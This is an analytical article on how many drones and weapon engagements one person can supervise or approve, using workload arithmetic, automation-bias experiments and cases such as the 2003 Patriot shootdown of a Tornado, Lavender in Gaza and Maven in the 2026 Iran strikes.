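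An operator who checked only the reported images could also miss incidents that the system failed to report. In six of the 11 unsuccessful missions, a drone flew over the incident but did not report it. In the other five, the system had not sent a drone near the incident.

Adding drones brought little benefit in these missions, regardless of how many the operator could handle. Average flight time fell only from 505 seconds with one drone to 363 with five, because every drone still had to fly to the area and back. Sautenkov and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of drones would make the flight only about 1.5 times as fast. They did not test human operators and acknowledge that any effect on people is still a hypothesis.

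### Were the old limits wrong?

The 2026 pilots could intervene in individual drones, and their practical range of five to ten is no higher than the 12 missiles reported before 2008. People supervised many more vehicles when they directed them in groups. In an account published by Oregon State University, Adams explains that one person cannot drive so many vehicles individually. She compares the commander to a quarterback in American football, who selects a play and makes small adjustments.

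One person could not have reached the OFFSET numbers by controlling each drone individually. Under the fan-out equation, a fan-out of 100 with 30-second interactions requires a neglect time of 2,970 seconds, or almost 50 minutes, but the OFFSET drones' batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes. If each drone needed a 30-second instruction only when its battery ran out, one person could have commanded between 21 and 41 of them. The commander on November 16 could send out far more because the opening plan had only eight tactics to watch, which is well within the old limits if each group counts as one vehicle.

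People can even control large groups of robots that have no autonomy. In *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments*, Becker, Ertel and McLurkin (2014) ran an online game in which each command moved every robot in the same direction. Players used between 1 and 500 simulated robots to push an object through a maze, and were fastest with about 130. In another task, players were faster when the screen showed only the swarm's average position and spread than when it showed every robot. They controlled the swarm as a single unit and did not need to attend to individual robots.

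The recent studies therefore differ in what the person did as well as in the number of vehicles:

| Study | Vehicles | What the person did | What researchers measured in people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xu and colleagues | 5–15, simulated | Supervised drones and intervened in individual ones | Awareness, workload and work done by six pilots |
| Adams and colleagues | About 100, real and simulated | Started plans and chose tactics for groups | Estimated and self-rated workload of two commanders |
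| Hunt and colleagues | 4–24, simulated | Watched short clips | Accuracy and self-rated workload of 34 viewers |
| Sautenkov and colleagues | 1–5, simulated | No participants | Nothing |
| Becker and colleagues | 1–500, simulated | Steered all the robots together | Completion times of thousands of players |

The old limits were mostly right for operators who had to understand and help each vehicle separately. Autonomy raised the number of vehicles they could handle this way, especially by taking over navigation, but most of the jump from about ten vehicles to 100 came from changing "supervise" to mean managing groups rather than individual vehicles. Managing groups works when any vehicle in a group can do the job and losing a few does not matter, but it does not help when one vehicle needs a decision of its own. Anyone who claims that one person can supervise 100 vehicles should also state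 how many groups the vehicles form and how often a single vehicle needs the operator.

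## How many weapon engagements one person can approve

Commanding vehicles in groups does not save much time if a person still has to judge every target separately. An engagement is one attack on one target, and the person who approves it has to decide whether the target is the right one and the attack is justified. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a directive on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That phrase does not set a minimum time per decision, which largely determines how many engagements one person can approve.

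### A steady stream of requests

If requests arrive steadily, the limit is

approvals per hour = 3,600 × allowed busy share / seconds per decision.

The seventy-percent limit on busy time leaves an operator 2,520 usable seconds per hour. That is enough for about eight approvals at five minutes each, 84 at 30 seconds or 126 at 20 seconds.

This also limits the number of armed vehicles. Suppose each drone finds three targets an hour. An operator who takes 30 seconds per decision can approve attacks for 28 drones, but one who takes five minutes can approve them for only two. A longer neglect time does not raise these limits, because the drones still find targets at the same rate.

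The formula assumes that the person only approves attacks. Six of the example drones (neglect time 240 seconds, interaction time 30 seconds) already keep their operator busy 67 percent of the time, which leaves room for only four 30-second approvals an hour.

Software can propose engagements much faster than anyone can review them. In DASH 2, a US Air Force experiment in battle planning, two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to MilitarySpot's *Air Force Using AI in Complex Battlespaces*. At 84 decisions an hour, one person would need 71 hours to review 6,000. Most were alternatives to one another, so nobody would need to review them all, but the software would then have to choose which to show. Sharkey (2018) warns in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* that people tend to accept the top target on a ranked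 list unless they have enough time and attention to deliberate.

### Requests that expire

Many requests are useful only for a short time, because a target may move or a drone may run low on fuel. Suppose requests arrive at random at the sustained limit of 84 an hour, and decisions average 30 seconds but vary as in the simplest queueing model. About 30 percent of decisions will come more than two minutes after the request. The rate has to fall to about 30 requests an hour to reduce that share to 5 percent, and the person is then busy only a quarter of the time.

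The limit is tighter still when requests arrive together. The number one person can decide is the time before they expire divided by the time per decision, rounded down. If 50 requests arrive at once and lapse after two minutes, a person who takes 30 seconds each can decide

120/30 = 4.

The 50 requests add up to 25 minutes of work, or 42 percent of an hour, so a check against the sustained limit would not reveal the problem. Deciding all 50 in time would take 13 people, each busy for about 3 percent of the hour if no other requests came. One person would have only 2.4 seconds for each request.

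Even four may be too many, because the person also has to choose which requests to consider. If they spend 20 seconds looking through the list, they have time for only three decisions.

### Four ways to arrange approval

The usual arrangement is management by consent, in which the person approves each engagement separately.

A person can also approve a batch, such as a plan to attack ten targets. This saves time if some checks apply to the whole batch. Suppose 20 of the 30 seconds go to checks that cover all ten targets, such as whether friendly troops are nearby, and the other 10 seconds go to checks specific to each target. The batch then takes 20 + 10 × 10 = 120 seconds, and the sustained limit rises from 84 engagements an hour to 210. Someone who approved each batch after 30 seconds could reach 840 an hour, but would spend an average of only three seconds on each target.

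Under advance approval, a commander sets the permitted area, target types and time period for attacks before any target appears. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* argues that these limits can matter more than an operator's last-minute intervention. It also acknowledges that commanders rarely know everything about how a system will perform or how the environment may change. Suppose civilians enter the area while the weapons are attacking a target every 30 seconds. If the operator takes 90 seconds to notice and 30 to cancel the approval, the weapons may make four more attacks in that time.

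Under management by exception, an attack goes ahead unless the operator vetoes it. The time per decision still limits how many attacks the operator can review, but it no longer limits how many the weapons carry out.

| Arrangement | Sustained limit per hour | If the person is late | 50 requests at once, two minutes to decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each engagement | 84 | The request lapses | 4 decided, 46 lost |
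| Batch of ten | 210 | The whole batch lapses | 10 decided, 40 lost |
| Advance approval | None from decision time | Attacks continue after conditions change | Up to 50 attacks, none reviewed separately |
| Veto | None on attacks, 84 on reviews | The weapon fires without review | 4 reviewed, 46 attacks without review |

When an operator is overloaded, the weapons therefore hold fire on unreviewed targets under consent but attack them under a veto. Suppose five of the 50 proposed targets are wrong, and the operator has time to review four and judges them all correctly. Under consent, the weapons attack an average of 3.6 correct targets and no wrong ones, and 41.4 correct targets are lost. Under a veto, they attack all 45 correct targets and an average of 4.6 wrong ones. The operator does the same work in both cases, and the designer's choice of default determines whether the weapons attack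 the other 46 targets.

If the veto period were shortened to 30 seconds, the time allowed in Cummings and Mitchell's simulator, the operator could review only one of the 50 attacks.

Switching to a less demanding arrangement may not require new equipment. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. A commander who is losing engagements may therefore be able to remove the approval step by changing an order, if policy allows it.

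### The quality of fast approvals

Under these limits, a decision counts as complete once the person answers, even if the answer is wrong. Several experiments have tested how well people judge a computer's proposals.

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents while following instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a conflict, either because the instruction had incompatible goals or because the aircraft's automation carried it out wrongly. Pilots often missed the conflict and let the automation proceed, especially under time pressure. They were most likely to miss the automation's mistakes when it did more than they expected. Similarly, someone who approves an attack on one truck might not notice that the plan includes a second.

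Sharkey cites a similar finding about Tomahawk missiles from Cummings's *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006). When the computer's recommendations were wrong, operators who only had to approve them were significantly less accurate. Sharkey considers this automation bias a reason to reject approval of computer-selected targets altogether.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed 135 people eight images for 0.65 seconds each, every one with a symbol marking it as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs, but they did not know that its opinions were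 random.

When the robot disagreed, people changed their identification 58 percent of the time. Their first answers were right in 72 percent of trials, but accuracy fell to 54 percent when the robot disagreed. If their first answers were equally accurate in those trials, these figures imply that people abandoned about 53 percent of their correct answers and 72 percent of their wrong ones. They could therefore tell their correct answers from their wrong ones to some extent, but not well enough to ignore the robot's random advice.

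More time would probably not have helped, because participants could already look at the image for as long as they liked. The symbol was gone, so they had nothing to check the robot's assessment against. Holbrook and colleagues note that they did not intend the task to reproduce military target identification.

Military training may reduce the problem. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 civilians aged 25 or younger who had attended university. The civilians came from a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, described in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most trials they then received advice that was randomly right or wrong, were told it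 came from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

Across all the easier trials with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time and civilians 9.0 percent. For trials with wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues estimate rates of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as accuracy in practice rounds. The adjustment matters because people who cannot do a task have good reason to take advice. Civilians got only 52 percent of the practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing, while cadets got 77 percent.

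Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, and treat this as a sign of algorithm aversion, or undue distrust of a computer. The figure probably overstates distrust, because the analysis seems to include trials in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was already right and kept that answer would then count as rejecting correct advice. Each cadet did five easier trials, and four of the nine versions of a trial had AI advice, so about 524 trials should have included it. The analysis covers 516, nearly all of them.

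People followed bad advice much less often in this experiment than in the one by Holbrook and colleagues. One likely reason is that they could compare the aircraft with a guide, although the tasks and participants also differed in other ways. If that is the reason, an approver needs evidence to examine as well as time. The cadets were students identifying pictures, not officers approving real attacks. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, concludes from a study of Airbus and Boeing designs that interfaces can contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

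Neither experiment tested a veto, where the main danger is failing to act. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they could measure only mistakes people made by following advice, not mistakes made because no advice or alert came.

Faster approvals can increase errors more than they increase output. Suppose one proposed attack in ten is wrong, and someone who takes 30 seconds per decision approves 8 percent of the wrong ones. At 84 decisions an hour, this person approves about 0.7 wrong attacks an hour. If cutting the time to 20 seconds doubles the share of missed errors to 16 percent, the same person makes 50 percent more decisions (126 an hour) but approves three times as many wrong attacks (about two an hour).

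Better software makes fewer wrong proposals, but Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

### More delegation or less

Some people conclude from these limits that armed forces should let machines make more decisions. If an approver can deal with only four of 50 incoming missiles, requiring individual approval could lead to the loss of the ship. Former US Air Force secretary Frank Kendall said in July 2026 that machines can outperform human operators in some cases, according to *‘Let the AI do it’* (Stassis, 2026). Deptula argues in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* that well-designed autonomous weapons could make the use of force more ethical, and that a ban or excessive regulation would be counterproductive.

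People also make mistakes by overruling machines. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

The Air Force's planning experiments also support delegation. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that in the third experiment, the best AI systems produced plans in under a minute and 97 percent were viable, while people took about 19 minutes and 48 percent of their plans were viable. But a viable plan can still have the wrong target, so these figures are weak evidence about target approval. Results also varied between experiments. In the second, the AI tools made ten plans in about eight seconds while people made three in 16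 minutes, but Breaking Defense (2025) reported that some of the AI's plans would not have worked.

Others draw the opposite conclusion, that the limits show where human judgement has become a formality. Someone who has 2.4 seconds to approve an attack has time to press a button but not to weigh the evidence. Sharkey explains that people under time pressure think quickly and automatically, so they suppress doubt and ignore missing evidence. They may take a man firing a rifle for a combatant, when a quick look around would show that he is shooting at a wolf hunting his goats. Sharkey therefore rejects systems in which a computer selects a target and a person either approves it or has a short time to veto it. He would accept a list of targets from which a person chooses, but only if that person has the time and information to deliberate on each one.

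In September 2026, witnesses similarly warned Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control of AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. In June, after a presidential memorandum ordered a rapid update of the 2023 directive, US senator Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary how the department would reduce the risks of any change that limited human judgement over the use of force.

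The two sides can agree on the arithmetic because their dispute is largely about the purpose of approval. If the purpose is to catch errors, there is little reason to require approval when the machine makes fewer errors than the approver. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) say human control should also make it possible to hold someone accountable and ensure that a moral agent makes decisions that affect people's lives. Neither greater accuracy nor a 2.4-second approval achieves either of these purposes.

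McFarland explains in *Minimum levels of human intervention* that international humanitarian law does not explicitly require any particular type or degree of human intervention, but that the people involved must be able to intervene enough to meet their legal obligations. How much intervention that takes depends on the target. An operator has little to deliberate about when a missile is flying towards a warship in open sea, but may need minutes to judge a man with a rifle in a village.

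*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes replacing the concept of meaningful human control with one of command, to ease the conflict between the benefits of autonomy and people's reluctance to give up control. Advance approval would fit this concept, since a commander sets the limits without deciding on each attack. The commander has time to deliberate, but has to make the judgement before anyone has seen the targets.

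Commanders can also keep approval careful by adding approvers or attacking fewer targets, much as air traffic managers split a sector or delay flights. This works when a force chooses its own pace, but not when it is defending itself against a sudden attack.

### What the approval limits leave out

The formula assumes that all the evidence is on the screen when the request arrives. Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* reports that Article 36, a British campaign group, thinks an operator needs information including the context of the target area, the reason the system suggested the target and the aims of the mission. Suppose finding such information takes another five minutes for one request in ten. The average decision then takes 60 seconds instead of 30, and the sustained limit falls from 84 an hour to 42. If requests expire after two minutes, those that need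 the extra work will lapse under consent and go ahead under a veto, unless the operator rejects them without waiting for the evidence.

Legal review can impose a lower limit than the approver does. Suppose one request in five needs a lawyer, who spends four minutes on it. A lawyer who is busy 70 percent of the time can review 10.5 requests an hour, which supports about 52 requests an hour in total. Making the approver faster would not raise this limit, but adding a second lawyer would.

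Rules on human judgement can require better information and records without ensuring that anyone has time to use them. In 2026 a US Senate panel approved a framework that would require weapon systems to record how they select targets, give controllers adequate monitoring data and let them intervene. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* lists no minimum time per decision among the requirements.

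The limits also don't account for errors that several decisions share. If each of ten targets has an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong, there is about a 10 percent chance that at least one is wrong and almost no chance that all ten are. But if all ten come from one map that has a 1 percent chance of being out of date, there is a 1 percent chance that every attack is wrong. The average number of wrong attacks is 0.1 in both cases, but the shared map makes it far more likely that all ten are wrong.

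Such errors can affect many proposals at once. MilitarySpot reports that in one case in the DASH 2 experiment, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90, so one flaw caused about two-thirds of the invalid ones. A second approver gives little protection against this kind of error. If two people each miss 10 percent of errors independently, together they miss only 1 percent. But if they check the targets against the same outdated map, both will approve the same wrong attacks.

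## What is recorded about approval speed in real targeting

Reports of how fast people approve attacks often mix up three measurements. Seconds per decision is the time one person spends judging one target. Decisions per person is how many of these judgements one person makes in a given period. Preparation time covers all the other work before an attack, such as finding the target, collecting intelligence and choosing a weapon. Software could cut preparation from two hours to two minutes while the approver still spends 30 seconds on the decision.

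Attack totals for a whole force don't show how quickly one person approves targets either. A thousand attacks in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but if 20 approvers are on duty at any time, each has almost half an hour per target.

### One minute to identify a Tornado

The best-documented case is the mistaken shooting down of a Royal Air Force Tornado by a US Patriot battery on March 22, 2003. The aircraft was descending towards its base in Kuwait when the battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew fired, and both airmen died. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide.

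Cummings and colleagues write that the Patriot fired unless an operator vetoed the launch within roughly 15 seconds, but in the British account of the Tornado case, the crew had longer and launched the missile themselves, which is closer to management by consent. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee that reviewed the Patriot's performance in Iraq, describes the operating protocol as "largely automatic" but gives no time limit. The 15-second veto may apply to another way of operating the system, but it describes the Tornado case poorly.

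A minute is twice as long as the 30-second decisions in the approval calculations, and nothing in the British account suggests that the battery crew had a queue of other targets. They mainly lacked evidence. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had a fault that the aircrew did not know about. The battery had no codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the US, so the battery crew had no wider picture of the airspace. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were also very broad, because they covered types used worldwide.

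Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the system would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the crew that fired had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and if the track had been a real missile, the delay could have killed them. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew had fired in perceived self-defence and followed existing procedures.

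Patriot units also shot at a second friendly aircraft, which the system had classified as a ballistic missile, and killed its pilot. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days that the Defense Science Board examined, so Patriot units fired on friendly aircraft about once in every 20,000 flights. But they engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles in that time, so two of their 11 engagements (18 percent) were against friendly aircraft. A large share of the cases that reach an approver can therefore be errors even when the system identifies almost every aircraft correctly.

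The board thought the automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. It recommended more operator involvement and control, which would require new software, displays and training.

The one-minute figure is fairly reliable because the British investigators had the flight recorder, the wreckage and witness statements from both countries. The evidence on the causes is less complete. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, and according to its public summary, there was often too little data to identify the causes exactly.

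### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The most quoted figure for approval speed comes from "B.", a senior Israeli intelligence officer who said he spent about 20 seconds on each suspected junior militant. He was one of six officers whom +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call interviewed for an April 2024 investigation, which Transcend's *‘Lavender’* (2024) reprints. The officers described software called Lavender that rated people in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be militants. B. said he reviewed dozens of them a day and checked only that each target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks.

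B. said that permission to bomb also depended on an examination of the expected harm to civilians, which was not part of the 20 seconds. He did not say how long that examination took. Later accounts left out some of this detail. In a follow-up article, +972 Magazine wrote that officers, in the plural, had spent 20 seconds signing off on individual strikes.

B.'s checks were probably short because the army required so little of him, not because his queue was overloaded. Fifty checks of 20 seconds take about 17 minutes, a small part of a working day, although he presumably had other duties. According to the officers, the army adopted Lavender's lists after people examined a random sample of several hundred targets and found about 90 percent correct. From then on, officers did not have to look at the raw intelligence or ask why the software had chosen someone.

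Checking a sample of targets can show how often the software is wrong, but not which of the remaining targets are wrong. For a measured accuracy of 90 percent in a sample of 300, the margin of error is about three percentage points. The remaining check could catch a woman marked by mistake, but B. said most errors involved the wrong man, such as a militant's brother or son who now had the militant's phone. Looking at the same information for two minutes would hardly have helped to catch those errors.

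The error rate also depends on the rating at which the army counted someone as a target, so a sample taken at one threshold is weak evidence of accuracy at a lower one. B. said that on days without enough targets, officers attacked people with lower ratings, and that a broader definition included police and civil defence workers.

B. defended the approach, saying he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another officer argued that checking the evidence was worth the time only when the target was a senior commander. These are arguments that speed justifies more errors, or that people would make even more errors. Neither justifies calling a 20-second check a review of the evidence.

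Before the war, approval was much slower. Officers had to cross-check evidence that a target was a senior militant and find out where he lived and when he was at home. Several people discussed each target and a legal adviser signed it off, according to the *Guardian*'s sources, quoted in Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*.

Whether the army could have kept a careful check depends on how much work it involved. At its peak, Lavender marked 37,000 people:

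| Time per person marked | Total work | Staff needed to finish in ten eight-hour days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | 3 |
| 5 minutes | 3,083 hours | 39 |
| 4 hours | 148,000 hours | 1,850 |

The Conversation cites a report in which an Israeli intelligence source called human review of every AI-generated target "not feasible at all". This is believable if review means a full investigation of each person, but about 40 reviewers would have been enough to spend five minutes on each target, if the evidence was ready to read.

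The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects much of this account. In its reply to the *Guardian*, it denied using AI to identify militants and said the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and require an individual assessment of the military advantage and expected civilian harm.

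The reply gives no review times or numbers of approvals. An officer can spend 20 seconds on a target even when a directive requires an independent examination, so the reply does not settle whether B.'s figure is accurate. The two accounts directly conflict on whether the software identified militants. The general description is fairly well supported because it comes from six sources with first-hand experience, but they are anonymous, and only one of them gave the 20-second figure. Logs showing when officers opened and approved each target could settle how long the reviews took.

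Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza by mid-December 2023, or about 320 a day, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). This total does not show how long each approval took, which could be a few seconds or several hours depending on the number of approvers.

### Twenty people in place of two thousand

The US military's Maven Smart System combines data from satellites, drones and other sensors, highlights possible targets, and passes requests from analysts to commanders and firing units. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study from the Georgetown research centre CSET, reports that about 20 people using Maven in the army's 18th Airborne Corps' Scarlet Dragon exercises matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with more than 2,000 staff.

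Most of the time saved may have come from getting data faster. Drew Cukor, the founding director of the programme that produced Maven, said that before such software, people spent about 97 percent of their time getting data and 3 percent analysing it, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. If a target took 100 minutes of work in those proportions, software that delivered the data instantly would cut the job to three minutes. The same staff could then handle about 33 times as many targets without analysing any of them faster.

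The approver would then become the bottleneck. Someone who used to receive two requests an hour would receive about 67. Reviewing them would take 56 percent of the hour at 30 seconds each, and more than the whole hour at a minute each. A large rise in output therefore puts pressure on approvers to hurry, but it does not prove that anyone is approving attacks hastily.

Army leaders hope that Maven will let firing units make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If all 20 members of a cell spent the whole hour making decisions, each would have 72 seconds per target. If only two had the authority to approve attacks, each would have about seven seconds. The figure is a goal, though people often quote it as if an exercise had achieved it.

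Probasco's comparison is useful evidence about staffing but weak evidence about judgement. It comes from an exercise with practice targets, and the study relies heavily on unattributed interviews with people who developed or used the system. The study was meant to explain how the army built Maven, so it does not compare how many wrong targets each cell approved.

CSIS, a Washington think tank, concludes that the Maven software can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous. It bases this on users' ability to check the software's labels, which shows only that careful review is possible. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis of early Maven use in Somalia, found no evidence that the software reduced harm to civilians. Civilian harm increased when the US introduced Maven, but that alone does not show that Maven caused the increase.

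### A thousand targets in a day

Maven had its largest known test in the war that the US and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026. US forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) traces that count to the *Washington Post*, so it is less well confirmed than the number of articles repeating it suggests.

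The total later passed 13,000 targets. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, which relies on a Central Command fact sheet, gives the period as 38 days, while O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives it as one month. The average was therefore about 340 to 430 targets a day. The first day's total was probably much higher partly because planners had prepared targets before the war, which would have given approvers more time than the 24-hour figure suggests.

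Neither total shows how long anyone spent on an approval. Harper reported in September that more than 100,000 personnel now use Maven (2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), but this figure does not show how many of them approve attacks.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI had helped cut processes from hours or days to seconds. He was referring to preparation, not the time taken to approve each target. Threat intelligence also reportedly reaches cockpits in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes, but this does not involve approving targets.

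The closest thing to a public statement about review time comes from Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at a think tank. He told O'Connor that operators' windows for reviewing targets were "exceedingly small". He gave no number, and O'Connor does not present him as someone who took part in the operation.

On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. US officials have confirmed American involvement to several news outlets, which blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. If outdated intelligence was the main cause, more time would have helped only if the approver had spent it finding a newer source. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk was that no one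 would check the results afterwards, since a force that does not check cannot learn whether its tools make things better or worse.

The public record has a figure for seconds per decision in only two of these cases:

| Case | Time per decision | Decisions per person | Preparation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | About a minute available | One described | Automatic classification |
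| Gaza, from 2023 | About 20 seconds, from one officer | Dozens a day, from the same officer | Lengthy before the war, largely automated afterwards |
| Scarlet Dragon exercises | No figure | No figure | About 20 staff instead of more than 2,000 |
| Iran, 2026 | "Exceedingly small" | No figure | Some processes cut from hours or days to seconds |

### Drones that finish the attack

With some attack drones, the operator only chooses a target, such as a vehicle, and locks on to it. The drone then flies the last stretch by itself, even if jamming cuts its radio link. Suppose choosing and locking on takes 15 seconds and flying the last stretch by hand takes 60. Automating that last stretch cuts the operator's work from 75 seconds to 15, so one person can make five times as many attacks without judging any target faster.

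More time also passes between the approval and the strike. If a civilian walks up to the vehicle 30 seconds after the operator locks on, an operator flying by hand can turn the drone away, but one who has lost the radio link cannot. Livingstone (2026) reported in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that a Ukrainian drone developer saw a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in the Minab strike. That is an informed opinion about the risk, but good public data on how long drone operators take to approve a target, or how many attacks each approves in a shift, seem to be lacking.

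### What the rules require

No rule described here sets a minimum review time or a maximum number of engagements per person.

The 2023 US directive on autonomy in weapons requires "appropriate" human judgement and distinguishes weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action, and it usually needs an additional review by senior officials. A drone that completes an attack on a target its operator chose would normally count as semi-autonomous, whether the choice took two seconds or ten minutes.

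That text may change, because the presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered a rapid update. In the same month, Trump told the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). Just Security argued in July that the directive's definitions needed updating but not replacing, because people still disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. Clearer definitions would help decide which weapons need extra review, but would not set how long an operator should look at a target.

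*Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reported that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill in Congress to ensure that people keep authority over lethal force. People could keep that authority and still use it very quickly. The framework that Arms Control Today described requires records and monitoring data, which could at least make approval times easier to investigate.

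On November 21, 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts have two years to draft them, and governments have not decided whether the rules will be legally binding. Even a strict treaty might not cover software such as Lavender or Maven, which recommends targets but leaves the attack to people.

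Workload can be given a numerical limit, as in air traffic control, where EUROCONTROL sets a limit of 42 minutes of recorded work an hour. A single minimum time for approving a target would be harder to justify, because some targets need much more thought than others. Designers could set different minimums for different kinds of target, but an operator could still meet them by simply waiting before pressing the button.

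A minimum time per decision or a cap on approvals per hour would not have prevented the best-documented failures. The Patriot crew had a minute for one decision, so a 30-second minimum would have changed nothing. A cap of 84 approvals an hour would not have restrained an officer who approved dozens of targets a day. A rule about which evidence a person must examine would have mattered more in both cases. Limits on time and numbers would matter most for a cell trying to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, where even a conscientious approver may not have time to open the evidence.
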